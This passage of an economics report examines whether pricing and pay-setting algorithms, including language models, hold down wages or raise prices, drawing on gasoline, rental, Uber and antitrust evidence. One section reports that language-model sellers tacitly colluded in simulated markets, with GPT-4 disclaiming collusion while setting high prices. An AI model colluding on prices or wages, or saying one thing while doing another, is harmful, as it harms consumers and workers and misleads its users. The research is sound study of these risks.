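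Language models can also miss the competitive price because they trade badly. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a classic double-auction experiment with language models. Human traders in the original experiment had come within 0.03 of the competitive price of 2.00 by the fifth round, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ended at 2.24 and GPT-5.4 at 1.82. GPT-5.4 averaged only 3.5 trades in the fifth round, when 6 would have been efficient.

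### What would carry over to employers

A search of research preprints found no experiment in which language models act as competing employers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labor market, but its models are the workers. It finds that open bidding and flat-fee contracts speed up the fall in pay.

The closest substitute for a wage-setting experiment is an auction experiment by Fish and colleagues, because bidders, like employers, gain by paying less. Two GPT-4 bidders repeatedly competed for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bid won. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value, and it did when the bidders were told in the prompt that higher bids win more often. When they were told instead that lower bids mean lower payments, each earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction, which implies that the winner paid about 77 percent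 of it.

If the item were an hour of work worth $30, the worker would get about $23. None of the $7 gap would come from monopsony power, since the seller has no preference between the bidders. But the experiment had only 12 runs per prompt. Each auction was also for a single item, whereas a real employer that raises its offer may also have to raise the pay of its existing staff.

The auction suggests that ordinary instructions could affect wages. The same model may set quite different pay for a manager who asks for low labor costs than for one who asks for quick hiring, even though neither mentions competitors. Researchers could test this by putting language models into Dawid and colleagues' circle market and checking whether wages fall below 19.6.

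Speed is less of an obstacle than for trial-and-error programs. The all-Claude markets settled within 10 to 15 periods, which would take about a year if employers reviewed pay monthly. Feedback in real labor markets would be slower and noisier, though.

A bigger difference between these experiments and wage setting is the starting point. The sellers had no price history, opened far above the competitive price and often stopped adjusting before they reached it. Employers would start from the wages they already pay, so a model that soon stops adjusting might leave wages there. This could still hurt workers over time if wages stayed flat while the cost of living rose.

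Employers whose software uses the same underlying model might also get the same advice. Claude sellers opened at 2.50 in all 220 cases, without seeing anyone else's price. Two hospitals that ask one model what to pay a new nurse could receive similar figures, especially since the model's training data includes text about real salaries. The hospitals could then settle on a common wage, but that wage could just as well be the competitive one. Nurses can also ask the model what they should earn.

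Knowledge of the law may not prevent tacit collusion either. When asked directly, GPT-4 said it would not help a seller collude, but it set high prices in the experiments. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, words such as "collusion" appeared in the notes for about a third of DeepSeek's pricing decisions and more than a fifth of those by Claude and Gemini. DeepSeek sellers described their final price as tacit collusion even in markets where it was close to the competitive level.

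## Field data on pricing and pay algorithms in use

Simulated markets contain only what their designers put into them, so economists have also looked for signs of collusion where firms already use pricing software. The two most detailed studies cover gasoline and apartments. Researchers have much less evidence about pay algorithms.

### Gasoline stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German gas stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time, and apps show the prices to drivers. AI pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these price records to study how the software affected stations' profit margins.

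One such product is Pricecast Fuel, from the Danish company a2i Systems. In an early draft, Assad and colleagues explain that the program first trains on a station's past sales, its competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather. It then sets prices, observes the resulting sales and adjusts. That makes it a learning agent, although a2i has not published exactly how it works.

No public list shows which stations use such software, so the researchers inferred it from each station's behavior. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the four markers that they and their coauthors used: how often a station changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, they looked for the week when the station's behavior changed most abruptly. If at least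 two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were advertising the new software.

A station without the software might look like an adopter because it was reacting to a rival that had it. According to the early draft, this is unlikely because in many two-station markets, only one station appeared to have adopted the software.

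Stations that buy software may also differ from the rest in ways that affect profit, such as having better managers. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may subsidize software for reasons unrelated to any one station. With this method, the study found that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. That estimate would be biased if the brands that promoted software changed their pricing policies at the same time.

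The software could have raised margins by predicting demand better or by weakening competition. To distinguish between these explanations, Assad and colleagues compared stations with and without local competitors. In their 2021 draft, average margins did not change significantly at stations that adopted the software but had no competitor in their ZIP code. In ZIP codes with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38 percent, and prices rose by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Better forecasting should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

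The estimated effect varies between versions of the study. Assad and the same coauthors reported 28 percent in a 2020 working paper, for markets where both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov report almost 40 percent for markets with two or three stations, and Ershov reported 30 percent in a 2024 talk, according to a summary by MSI, a marketing research institute. The published version still finds that margins in these small markets rose only where every station adopted.

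Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude, as in Calvano's simulations. But Calvano's programs would have needed almost a century to learn to collude at one price change an hour. Commercial software may learn faster, partly because it starts with historical data. Station owners may also have taken months to trust it with their prices, although vendors say most customers let it run without human intervention.

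Once both stations had adopted the software, each also became more likely to answer the other's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Shell's price-matching policy doesn't easily explain these changes, because it began in 2015, two years before the software spread.

Clark and Ershov call this immediate matching "somewhat analogous" to a punishment strategy. But a station might match a price cut because that is its most profitable response, so the finding is weaker evidence of learned punishment than of softer competition. The researchers couldn't tell whether stations in the same market used the same vendor.

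Gasoline is close to an ideal market for this kind of software. Stations sell nearly the same product, have few local competitors and learn each other's prices in real time. Employers know much less about each other's pay, and many adjust wages only once a year. The study makes it more plausible that software can weaken competition outside a simulation, but it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen with wages.

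### Rents: coordination or better forecasts

Apartments resemble jobs more closely in some ways, because renters, like workers, don't move often and care about more than money. Many US landlords get recommended rents from software. The largest vendor of this software, RealPage, settled a federal antitrust lawsuit in November 2025.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected adoption dates for pricing software by hand from archived industry surveys, press releases and the social media pages of property managers. They matched these with yearly rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, the sample had grown to about 37,000 buildings, and pricing software covered about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the rents that RealPage recommends.

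The software could raise rents by coordinating landlords, but it could also help each landlord respond faster to changes in demand. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) notes that its estimate covers only the effect of coordination, not the software's overall effect on rents.

A recession helps to distinguish good forecasting from coordination. When demand falls, a landlord with good forecasts cuts rents early and fills more apartments than its neighbors. Landlords who coordinate would keep rents higher and leave more apartments empty. Comparing rents during a boom can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict higher rents and more vacancies.

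Calder-Wang and Kim found that during the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings using the software had lower rents and higher occupancy than similar buildings without it. From 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and more vacancies. The result held when the researchers predicted whether a building adopted the software from how common it was in other cities where the building's manager operated. The software therefore seems to help landlords respond to the market, and some tenants benefited during the recession.

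The researchers also found that in neighborhoods where more buildings used the same software, those buildings charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Faster responses alone would have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction, as would strong demand, so neither is a good explanation for the result. Higher costs could still explain it, because a landlord with higher costs also charges more and rents out fewer apartments.

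To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants respond to rents in ten cities. If one building raises its rent by 1 percent, it loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data did so together, they would lose only about 1.3 percent. Similarly, an employer would lose more workers by cutting pay alone than if all employers cut pay together.

The researchers use these estimates to calculate the markup over cost that each kind of landlord would choose. Suppose an apartment rents for $1,500. A landlord who cared only about that building would want a markup of about $460, which implies a cost of $1,040. If landlords were maximizing their joint profit, the markup would be larger and the implied cost lower. A building's true cost shouldn't depend on how many similar buildings are nearby, although its markup should. The test therefore favors whichever assumption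 makes the implied costs less related to such factors.

Before 2018, joint profit maximization fit the data better than independent pricing among users of the same software. The test statistics were 2.93 for RealPage and 2.67 for its main competitor, Lease Rent Options, with values above 1.96 counted as significant. The test showed no significant coordination between users of different programs. RealPage bought Lease Rent Options at the end of 2017, and for the next two years the test could not distinguish full coordination from competition. The two programs seem to have kept running separately.

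Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the markup on each apartment in 2019, and as much as $78 in areas at the 75th percentile. With 4.2 million apartments using the software, the average comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.25 billion a year. (The paper gives a yearly total of $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its own monthly figure.)

The test shows only which of two assumptions fits the data better. Rents could look coordinated even if nobody meant to coordinate them. For example, a program that underestimated how easily tenants move away would recommend rents that are too high. It might do so if it estimated how tenants respond to rent changes from data in which many buildings changed their rents at once.

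The same mistake could lower wages. In the earlier example of a worker who adds $30 an hour, the elasticity is 2 when one employer changes its pay and 1 when all employers do. Software that used the second figure to advise a single employer would recommend $15 instead of $20. If several rivals followed this advice, they would pay the collusive wage because of a statistical error.

Landlords who share data may also set different rents because they know more. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to account for this without knowing what each landlord knew. They calculate which costs could explain the observed rents without collusion, allowing for any information the landlords might have had. If no plausible cost can explain a rent, better information alone cannot account for it, and landlords would need some threat of future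 punishment to sustain it.

In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue that landlords gain little from coordinating. (Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.) They put the effect on rents at about 1.5 percent, citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, and attribute its small size to high occupancy, which averaged 94.3 percent in the US in February 2026. When most nearby buildings are full, tenants facing a rent increase have few places to go, so each landlord can charge a high rent without coordinating.

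They also argue that sharing occupancy data can intensify competition, because each landlord learns when its rivals have empty apartments and has to cut its own rent at those times. Better forecasts could also lower rents. A landlord who is unsure about future demand may hold an apartment empty, hoping to find a tenant who will pay more, and has less reason to wait if the forecast is reliable.

The argument about full buildings is reasonable, but a low national average doesn't mean the effect is small everywhere. If $25 is 1.5 percent of the rent, then $78 is nearly 5 percent. A similar argument applies to hiring, because a firm whose rivals have no vacancies can cut pay without losing many workers, so it gains little from coordinating with them. Wages could be very low in such a market, but mostly because of each employer's own power.

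### Fast pricing rules

Software can also raise prices without learning. Some online sellers use repricers, which set a price by applying a fixed rule to a rival's price. Calder-Wang and Kim cite Brown and MacKay (2023) and Musolf (2022), which found that repricers can lead to higher prices. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* models firms that choose pricing rules instead of prices and shows that prices may rise even without collusion.

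To apply this to wages, suppose one of the two employers on the circle has faster software. The software tracks the other employer's wage and immediately sets the most profitable wage in response, which is 9.8 plus half of the other employer's wage. The slower employer sets pay once a year and knows how its rival's software works.

If the slow employer raises its wage by 1, the fast one raises its own by 0.5, so the raise attracts only half as many workers as it would if the fast employer's wage stayed the same. The slow employer therefore does best by paying 14.4, below the competitive wage of 19.6, and the fast employer responds by paying 17. The slow employer earns 608.4 and the fast one 845, compared with 540.8 each under ordinary competition.

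Both firms pay less, and the collusion index for profits would be about 0.25, but this is not collusion in the sense of a reward-punishment strategy. The fast employer never gives up profit to punish its rival, and the slow one takes its rival's software into account. A researcher who saw wages fall after one employer bought this software could easily mistake the drop for tacit collusion.

However, the explanation doesn't fit the German gas stations very well. It predicts higher prices when one station is much faster than the other, but margins there stayed the same when only one station adopted algorithmic pricing.

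### Low pay on online platforms

An employer on an online platform can pay very little even without fast software or a cooperative rival. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, 2020) estimated the elasticity of labor supply to employers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using a large set of posted tasks and earlier experiments in which researchers varied the pay. The estimates were around 0.1, so an employer that raised pay by 10 percent would attract only about 1 percent more work.

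Naidu and Dube describe a separate experiment in which researchers offered slightly different pay for identical tasks on the same platform. Workers' acceptance rates again depended only modestly on the wage. This is strong evidence of monopsony power, and it involves no collusion.

Employers can also arrive at the same wage without coordinating. Hourly wages cluster at round numbers such as $10, which Naidu and Dube attribute to employers, especially less sophisticated ones, choosing a convenient figure. On Mechanical Turk, workers were no more willing to accept a round wage than one just below it.

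Employers with monopsony power can be this imprecise because small mistakes barely reduce their profit. On the circle, a firm that pays 20.6 instead of the competitive 19.6 loses less than 1 percent of its profit. In the data that Naidu and Dube describe, the jobs that paid exactly $10 seem to include some that would otherwise have paid more and some that would have paid less. Software that replaced round numbers with more precise wages would therefore raise pay for some workers and lower it for others, even if every employer still acted alone.

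### Uber's pay system

Researchers know the most about pay-setting software in ride-hailing, where drivers have detailed records of their trips and pay. Elsewhere, the evidence is mostly about what vendors sell. For example, Equitable Growth's list of 20 products that probably use machine learning to calculate pay doesn't show how many competing employers follow the products' recommendations.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyzes about 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers in the UK, in collaboration with drivers and union organizers. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' pay fell, Uber's share of the fare rose and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. Pay also became less predictable and more unequal. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, and the differences over time could also reflect other changes,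 such as more drivers competing for trips.

In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International, a nonprofit that represents drivers, filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam for about 241,000 drivers. The action covers seven countries, including the UK, France, Germany and Poland (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The claimants say that UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. They accuse Uber of pushing down earnings and breaking privacy laws (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*).

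Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* gives the claimants' account of how Uber's pay changed. Uber used to pay drivers by time and distance. In 2020 it began setting the price of each trip in advance, and in 2022 it made its commission variable in the UK. Uber said the variable commission would better match the supply of drivers with demand from riders, but the claimants say it allowed Uber to take more than half of the fare on some trips.

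The claim is about how one company pays its own drivers, so even if every part of it is true, it is not evidence of coordination between employers.

Pay that varies from trip to trip would also be hard for a rival platform to monitor. A rival can match a published rate per mile, but it can't easily tell whether Uber has raised pay if each driver gets a different offer. Drivers can't easily tell either, which makes it harder for them to compare platforms and may add to each platform's own power over pay.

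### Measured effects of agreements between employers

People have colluded over pay without algorithms. In the 2000s, several Silicon Valley technology companies, including Apple and Google, secretly agreed not to recruit one another's employees. A US Justice Department investigation ended the agreements. Gibson (2021), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, used data from the job site Glassdoor to compare salaries at these companies with salaries elsewhere, before and after the investigation. The agreements had lowered salaries at the companies involved by 5.6 percent on average, and had also reduced stock bonuses and job satisfaction.

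The result is similar in size to the loss of almost 5 percent in Gottfries and Jarosch's model of a no-poach agreement between two of ten employers. The agreement among a few employers had a measurable effect even though engineers at large technology companies usually have good alternatives. But the companies restricted recruiting instead of setting a common wage, and they did so through explicit agreements. The study therefore shows that employers gain from limiting competition with each other, but not that they could do it without talking.

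It also suggests roughly how large an effect researchers should look for. Software that lowered wages by 5 percent would cost someone on $60,000 about $3,000 a year. But if employers spread the cut over five years through slightly smaller raises, it would lower wages by only about 1 percent a year, which ordinary changes in the labor market could easily hide.

Prager (2025), in *Antitrust Enforcement in Labor Markets*, reviews the evidence behind cases of this kind. Antitrust agencies rarely enforced the law in labor markets until recently, but have become much more active since 2010. Evidence has also emerged that employers' power over pay often comes from conduct or mergers that antitrust law can address. But Prager finds that economists still haven't settled how to define a labor market or how best to include concentration in their models.

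The results of studies of algorithms depend heavily on how researchers define the market. Assad and colleagues could treat the gas stations in a ZIP code as competitors, but labor markets are harder to define. A nurse might consider every hospital within an hour's drive, or leave nursing for an office job, while a specialist surgeon might look across the whole country. If researchers draw the market too narrowly, they may conclude that all the competing employers use an algorithm when many of the real competitors do not.

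### No before-and-after study of rival employers

No published study appears to measure wages before and after competing employers adopt pay-setting algorithms. The Uber study compares pay before and after a change in software, but only at one company. The studies of no-poach agreements involve several employers but no software. The gasoline and rent studies cover both rival firms and software, but they measure prices rather than wages.

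One reason is that researchers rarely know which employers use the software. Both price studies had to solve this problem. Assad and colleagues could detect adoption from sudden changes in pricing because stations change their prices often. An employer that reviews pay once a year would produce too few observations for this method. Calder-Wang and Kim could use yearly rents only because landlords and vendors had announced who was using the software. Employers may be less willing to announce that an algorithm sets wages.

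Wages are also harder to observe than prices at a gas station. Job advertisements cover only new workers. Payroll records are more complete, but researchers would have to link them to the software each firm used and when the firm began using it.

Even with this information, the timing of adoption could mislead researchers. Naidu and Dube report that when workers were scarce after the pandemic, low-paid workers became much more likely to leave for better pay. Their wages rose enough to reverse roughly 40 percent of the increase since 1980 in the gap between high and low earners. Wages at employers that introduced pay-setting software during that period could therefore have risen even if the software was holding them down. A study would need to compare these employers with similar ones that didn't adopt the software, and check whether the effect was larger where all the main competitors had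 adopted it.

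## How one software vendor can align rival employers

Employers that use the same vendor can reach a common wage even if no program learns to hold back from raising pay, because the vendor sees all their pay data and advises all of them.

### From payroll data to a recommended wage

In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, the economist Joseph Harrington (2026) describes how tools that recommend prices work. A tool that recommends pay would work in roughly the same way. A hospital would pay the vendor a fee and connect its payroll system. The vendor would train a model on the hospital's data combined with data from other clients and outside sources. It would then feed in current data, and the model would recommend a wage or a range for, say, a night-shift nurse. A manager would accept or override the recommendation, and the vendor could see which from the next payroll.

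Before pooling the data, the vendor has to work out which job titles describe the same job, since one firm's "warehouse handler" may be another's "material handler". *What's My Employee Worth?* (Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia, 2022) studies a large US payroll company that used machine learning to sort its clients' job titles into 2,236 standard positions.

A vendor like this removes two of the obstacles to employer collusion described earlier. Its standard positions help employers form a common view of what each kind of worker should earn, and it can see the raises and bonuses they keep confidential.

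### Four ways a shared tool can align pay

Pooled private data can make each employer's pay respond to its rivals' circumstances. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, model sellers whose software can react to changes in demand that affect only a rival. Prices then move together more closely, especially if one vendor designs all the software. A pay tool could similarly recommend that a hospital offer a smaller raise after a rival hospital has filled its vacancies. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Data and Price Competition*, argue that information about rivals' prices can soften competition in a way that other information does not.

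A common model can also make the same mistake for every client. In the running example, a worker adds $30 an hour and the competitive wage is $20. Suppose the software recommends $18 and market-wide employment is, as before, proportional to the wage. An employer that makes this mistake alone loses about 20 of its 100 workers and would soon notice. If all its rivals make the same mistake, it loses only 10, and no rival is poaching its staff.

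The vendor might also design the software to maximize its clients' joint profit, so that it counts workers one client wins from another as a loss. In the example, it would recommend $15. The managers who accept that wage may not know how the software calculated it.

Finally, the vendor can press clients to follow its recommendations. It can see whether they comply and, as Harrington points out, threaten to withdraw the service if they don't. Clients are unlikely to send false data, because that would make the advice worse. Without pressure from the vendor, alignment depends on how readily managers take advice. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) notes that there is little direct research on how people coordinate when several in the same market get algorithmic advice.

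### What a vendor gains by its design

*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) shows why a vendor may not benefit from weakening competition among its clients, even though doing so would seem to make its software more valuable to them.

In the model, many firms sell similar products. Each firm's sales are

*a* − *b* × own price + *d* × average rival price

where *b* is larger than *d*. The strength of demand, *a*, keeps changing. Firms can't observe it, so they set one price for all conditions, while the vendor's software can adjust the price to *a*. The vendor charges a flat fee and chooses the design that lets it charge the most. If firms decide independently whether to buy, the highest fee a firm will pay is its profit with the software minus its profit without it, given that rivals are using it.

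Raising all the recommended prices would increase the profits of firms that use the software. But it would help a firm without the software even more, because that firm could undercut them. Firms would therefore be willing to pay less for the software, so the vendor does best by leaving the average price at the competitive level.

The vendor makes prices react more strongly to demand. If a share θ of firms use the software, the price rises by 1 / (2(*b* − *d*θ)) for each unit increase in demand, *a*, compared with 1 / (2*b* − *d*θ) if those firms had designed their own software. Users therefore charge more than they would under competition when demand is strong and less when it is weak, although the vendor isn't running a cartel. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, an earlier version with two firms, finds that this greater sensitivity raises industry profit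 and harms consumers.

Harrington's model is about prices, so applying it to wages is an inference. The algebra carries over if the markdown takes the place of the price. Suppose that each of many employers attracts

*s* + 10 × own wage − 5 × average rival wage

workers, each of whom adds $30 an hour. With *s* at its average of zero, the competitive wage is $20 and each employer has 100 workers, as in the running example. Half the time workers are plentiful (*s* = 30), and half the time they are scarce (*s* = −30). The table shows what employers would pay if all of them used the same kind of software.

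| Software | Wage when workers are plentiful | Wage when workers are scarce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Each employer designs its own | $18 | $22 | $20 |
| Vendor sells to employers that decide independently | $17 | $23 | $20 |
| Vendor sells to employers that agree to adopt together | $12 | $18 | $15 |

When employers decide independently, each earns an average of $1,045 an hour with the vendor's software and $1,000 without it, so the vendor can charge up to $45. If the vendor lowered every recommended wage by $1, its clients would earn $1,090. But an employer that refused the software could pay $19.75, hire some of the clients' workers and earn about $1,051, so the vendor could charge only about $39.

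If the employers agree that either all of them adopt the software or none does, an employer that refuses it no longer competes against low-paying rivals. The vendor can then recommend the collusive wages, which raise profit to $1,170, and charge up to $170. The agreement needs a way to keep employers in it, because an employer that left while the others stayed could earn about $1,266 by paying $18.75.

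### When employers can override the software

The model assumes that clients always follow the software. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) lets them override it, and the vendor responds by cutting off any firm that does. The average price still remains at the competitive level, but the vendor can make prices vary more with demand when firms care more about future profits. The paper discloses that a defendant in related litigation had retained Harrington, though no one connected with that litigation funded the study.

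In the wage example, an employer would rather pay $17.75 than the recommended $17 when workers are plentiful, and $22.25 rather than the recommended $23 when they are scarce. Overriding the software this way would earn the employer only about $6 more an hour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the vendor could prevent this by cutting its $45 fee by less than $1, which would make the software valuable enough to the client that the threat of losing it would deter overrides. Pressure to follow recommendations is therefore not proof of collusion, since a vendor may use it even when its software leaves average pay unchanged.

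### Telling coordination from a response to the market

Harrington's test measures how the average price at firms using the software changes as more firms adopt it. The average should stay the same if firms decide independently and rise if they have agreed to adopt together. In a labor market, such an agreement should make the average wage at those firms fall as more employers adopt. In the example, if half the employers were in the agreement, they would pay about $18.30 on average and the others about $19.76. If every employer were in it, the average would be $15.

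As with rents, researchers would have to look at wages in both good and bad times. An employer that pays $17 when workers are plentiful and $23 when they are scarce may just be responding to the market, even though the $17 wage could look like suppression on its own.

Harrington notes that the test can fail if early adopters differ from later ones, for example in their costs. It could also indicate an agreement where there is only the statistical error discussed with rents, in which software underestimates how strongly workers respond to one employer's pay. The error could grow as a tool gained clients, because more of them would change pay together. Average pay would then fall as adoption rose, even without an agreement.

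The result that average prices stay competitive also depends on how the vendor is paid. If it received a share of clients' payroll savings, for instance, it would have a more direct reason to recommend low wages. Harrington (2025), in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, warns that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without its clients' support or knowledge.

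### Salary surveys and live tools

Employers compared pay long before they had software like this. In the survey by Cullen and colleagues, 87.6 percent of the human resources staff who helped set salaries used benchmarks, which are statistics on what other employers pay for a job. In 1996, US antitrust agencies published conditions for pay surveys, initially for healthcare. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five employers had to contribute, with none supplying more than 25 percent of any figure. The agencies withdrew these conditions in 2023.

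Pave, which sells pay benchmarks, still requires five contributors and limits each one's share, but its data are much more recent. It collects them almost in real time from the systems of more than 8,900 companies and publishes new figures every month. Clients can also compare themselves with a group of at least 15 companies that they name.

| | Survey under the 1996 conditions | Pave's benchmark | Recommendation tool |
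|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | More than three months | Up to about a month | Can be current |
| What the employer receives | Statistics on pay | A range of market pay | A wage or range to offer |
| When the vendor sees the employer's response | At the next survey | Almost immediately | Almost immediately, if connected to payroll |

More recent data would let employers respond sooner when a rival raises pay, but a benchmark is a poor way to detect the raise. If five hospitals pay nurses $38, $39, $40, $41 and $42 an hour and the lowest-paying one raises its wage to $40, the median stays at $40. A vendor that recommends wages could detect the raise itself and change its advice to the other four hospitals without showing them any data.

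Pave says it makes no pay recommendations and that its safeguards prevent clients from working out what any one company pays. But a former employee told The Capitol Forum (*Pave*, 2026) that the monthly updates and custom peer groups could help competing employers coordinate. This allegation concerns what the product makes possible and doesn't show that any employer has coordinated.

Older ways of sharing pay data could also carry legal risk. WorldatWork's *Tread Lightly in Sharing Salary Data During Budget Planning* describes a federal case over poultry processors that shared plant workers' pay data, partly through an aggregator that did not meet the agencies' conditions.

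### The case for better pay data

In *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner and Londoño (2026) defend pricing software as "new technology to make an old process more efficient". They argue that firms have always searched for the right price by charging too much and then too little, which is slow and wasteful. In their view, software finds it faster, so goods go to the people who value them most and companies can see where to invest. They add that small firms that can't afford their own analysts can buy the same expertise as large ones, which makes it easier to enter a market.

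In hiring, the argument is that an employer who knows the going rate fills jobs sooner and doesn't lose staff by accidentally underpaying them. A new clinic that has never hired nurses would learn what it has to offer to compete with the hospital.

Cullen and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They compared 586 firms that gained access to the payroll company's benchmarks with 1,419 similar firms that did not. In the jobs that firms with access looked up, the average gap between their starting salaries and the market median fell from 19.8 percent before they had access to 14.9 percent afterward. Firms that would have paid less than the median raised their offers, and firms that would have paid more lowered them.

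Average pay barely changed overall, but it rose by 5.0 to 6.7 percent in lower-skill jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist. Many firms had been paying less than the median for these jobs. New hires in these jobs also seemed more likely to stay for a year. Better information can therefore make employers' wages more alike without collusion, sometimes to workers' benefit.

The study measures what individual firms did when they gained access to the benchmark, not what happens when every major employer in a town uses it. In Cullen and colleagues' theoretical model of that situation, average pay rises if all firms see the benchmark. But the model assumes that employers have no monopsony power, so it leaves out the conditions under which shared information is most likely to hurt workers.

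Defenders also point out that clients of one vendor need not all follow the same strategy. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, notes that one firm may set its software to gain market share and another to reduce inventory. It adds that a vendor whose software sets prices too high could lose out to a competing developer. An employer could likewise set a pay tool to fill vacancies quickly while its rival sets the same tool to save money. But this difference would do little for workers' pay if both settings started from a recommendation that was already too low.

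Useful software can also make collusion easier. Harrington's 2026 article considers a vendor that runs a cartel. A firm that leaves the cartel to undercut the others also loses the software's better forecasts. The more valuable those forecasts are, the further the vendor can raise prices above the competitive level before firms leave. Showing that a tool helps its clients therefore doesn't show that it is harmless.

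### Software as a cartel manager

Hovenkamp, a scholar of antitrust law, calls such software "the perfect cartel manager". Finding a cartel's most profitable price requires knowing its members' costs and how sales change with price. Small businesses that collude usually have only a rough idea of either. A program that receives all their costs, prices and sales can calculate that price and update it as conditions change.

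A vendor with only payroll data would find this harder with wages. Payroll records show what workers earn and when they leave, but not how much revenue they bring in. The vendor would need other data for that or would have to guess, though a guess might be good enough. Hovenkamp notes that a cartel price doesn't have to be accurate to be profitable and harmful, and in the running example, moving halfway to the collusive wage brought employers most of the extra profit.

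For Hovenkamp, the legal question is what the software's users agreed to do. Clients who send in data and receive combined figures are exchanging information, which is often lawful. But if each client commits to charging what the vendor recommends, they have formed a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, even if they never speak to each other. Harrington expects the difference to be hard to prove, because discussing prices with clients is a normal part of the vendor's job.

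### Employers that share only an underlying model

Employers could also receive similar advice without pooling data if they use the same large language model, whether directly or through different vendors. The model might interpret an instruction to control labor costs the same way for every employer. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) raises the related possibility that a vendor supplies several firms with the same learning program, which happens to learn to collude with copies of itself.

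The closest evidence comes from the pricing experiments described earlier, in which all-Claude markets were far more collusive than markets that mixed models from four companies. But all-DeepSeek markets were much less collusive than all-Claude ones, so sharing a model isn't enough to produce high prices.

Researchers could start by asking one model to recommend pay for the same job at many employers, then compare the spread of its recommendations with the spread of human managers' offers. Similar recommendations alone would not show collusion, because the model might be repeating typical salaries it has learned, including any markdown that employers with monopsony power already impose.

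## What the court cases show

Since 2022, hotel guests, tenants and doctors in the United States have sued firms that use a shared vendor's software to set prices or payments. The first such suit was filed against RealPage in October 2022, according to *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* (Kully and Kadoura, 2026). Judges have ruled much more often on whether the accusations are plausible than on whether they are true.

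### Why tacit collusion is lawful

The main US law in these cases is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts require plaintiffs to show that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably. An employer that sets its wages entirely on its own therefore can't violate Section 1, however low they are.

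The agreement doesn't have to be written or spoken. Courts describe it with phrases such as a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", according to the opinion in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, a 2026 hotel case on FindLaw.

Lawyers sometimes call an unspoken agreement tacit, which is easy to confuse with what economists call tacit collusion. In the first section's example of two warehouses, each manager holds pay down because the other would match a raise. A court could find an agreement if one manager remarks over lunch that nobody wants a bidding war, the other nods, and both then keep pay where it is. There is no agreement if they never meet and each just watches the other's job advertisements. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, another hotel case, Judge Bea (2025) states that firms that knowingly act alike because they observe and depend on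 each other do not violate Section 1.

Workers lose the same amount whether firms hold down wages by agreement or tacitly, so treating the two differently can look arbitrary. Courts defend the distinction by saying they don't want to punish firms for independent decisions. They can hardly tell a manager who expects a rival to match a raise to ignore that expectation. A remedy would also be hard to write. A judge can order managers to stop discussing pay, but might have to set the wage to end tacit collusion.

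Once plaintiffs have proved an agreement, its type determines what else they must show. An agreement among competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, so plaintiffs don't have to prove it did harm and the firms can't defend it as good for the market. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits in that market. In a hub-and-spoke case, plaintiffs try hard to prove an agreement among the competitors (the rim) because it can be illegal per se, while the vendor's contract with each client is usually judged under the more lenient rule of reason.

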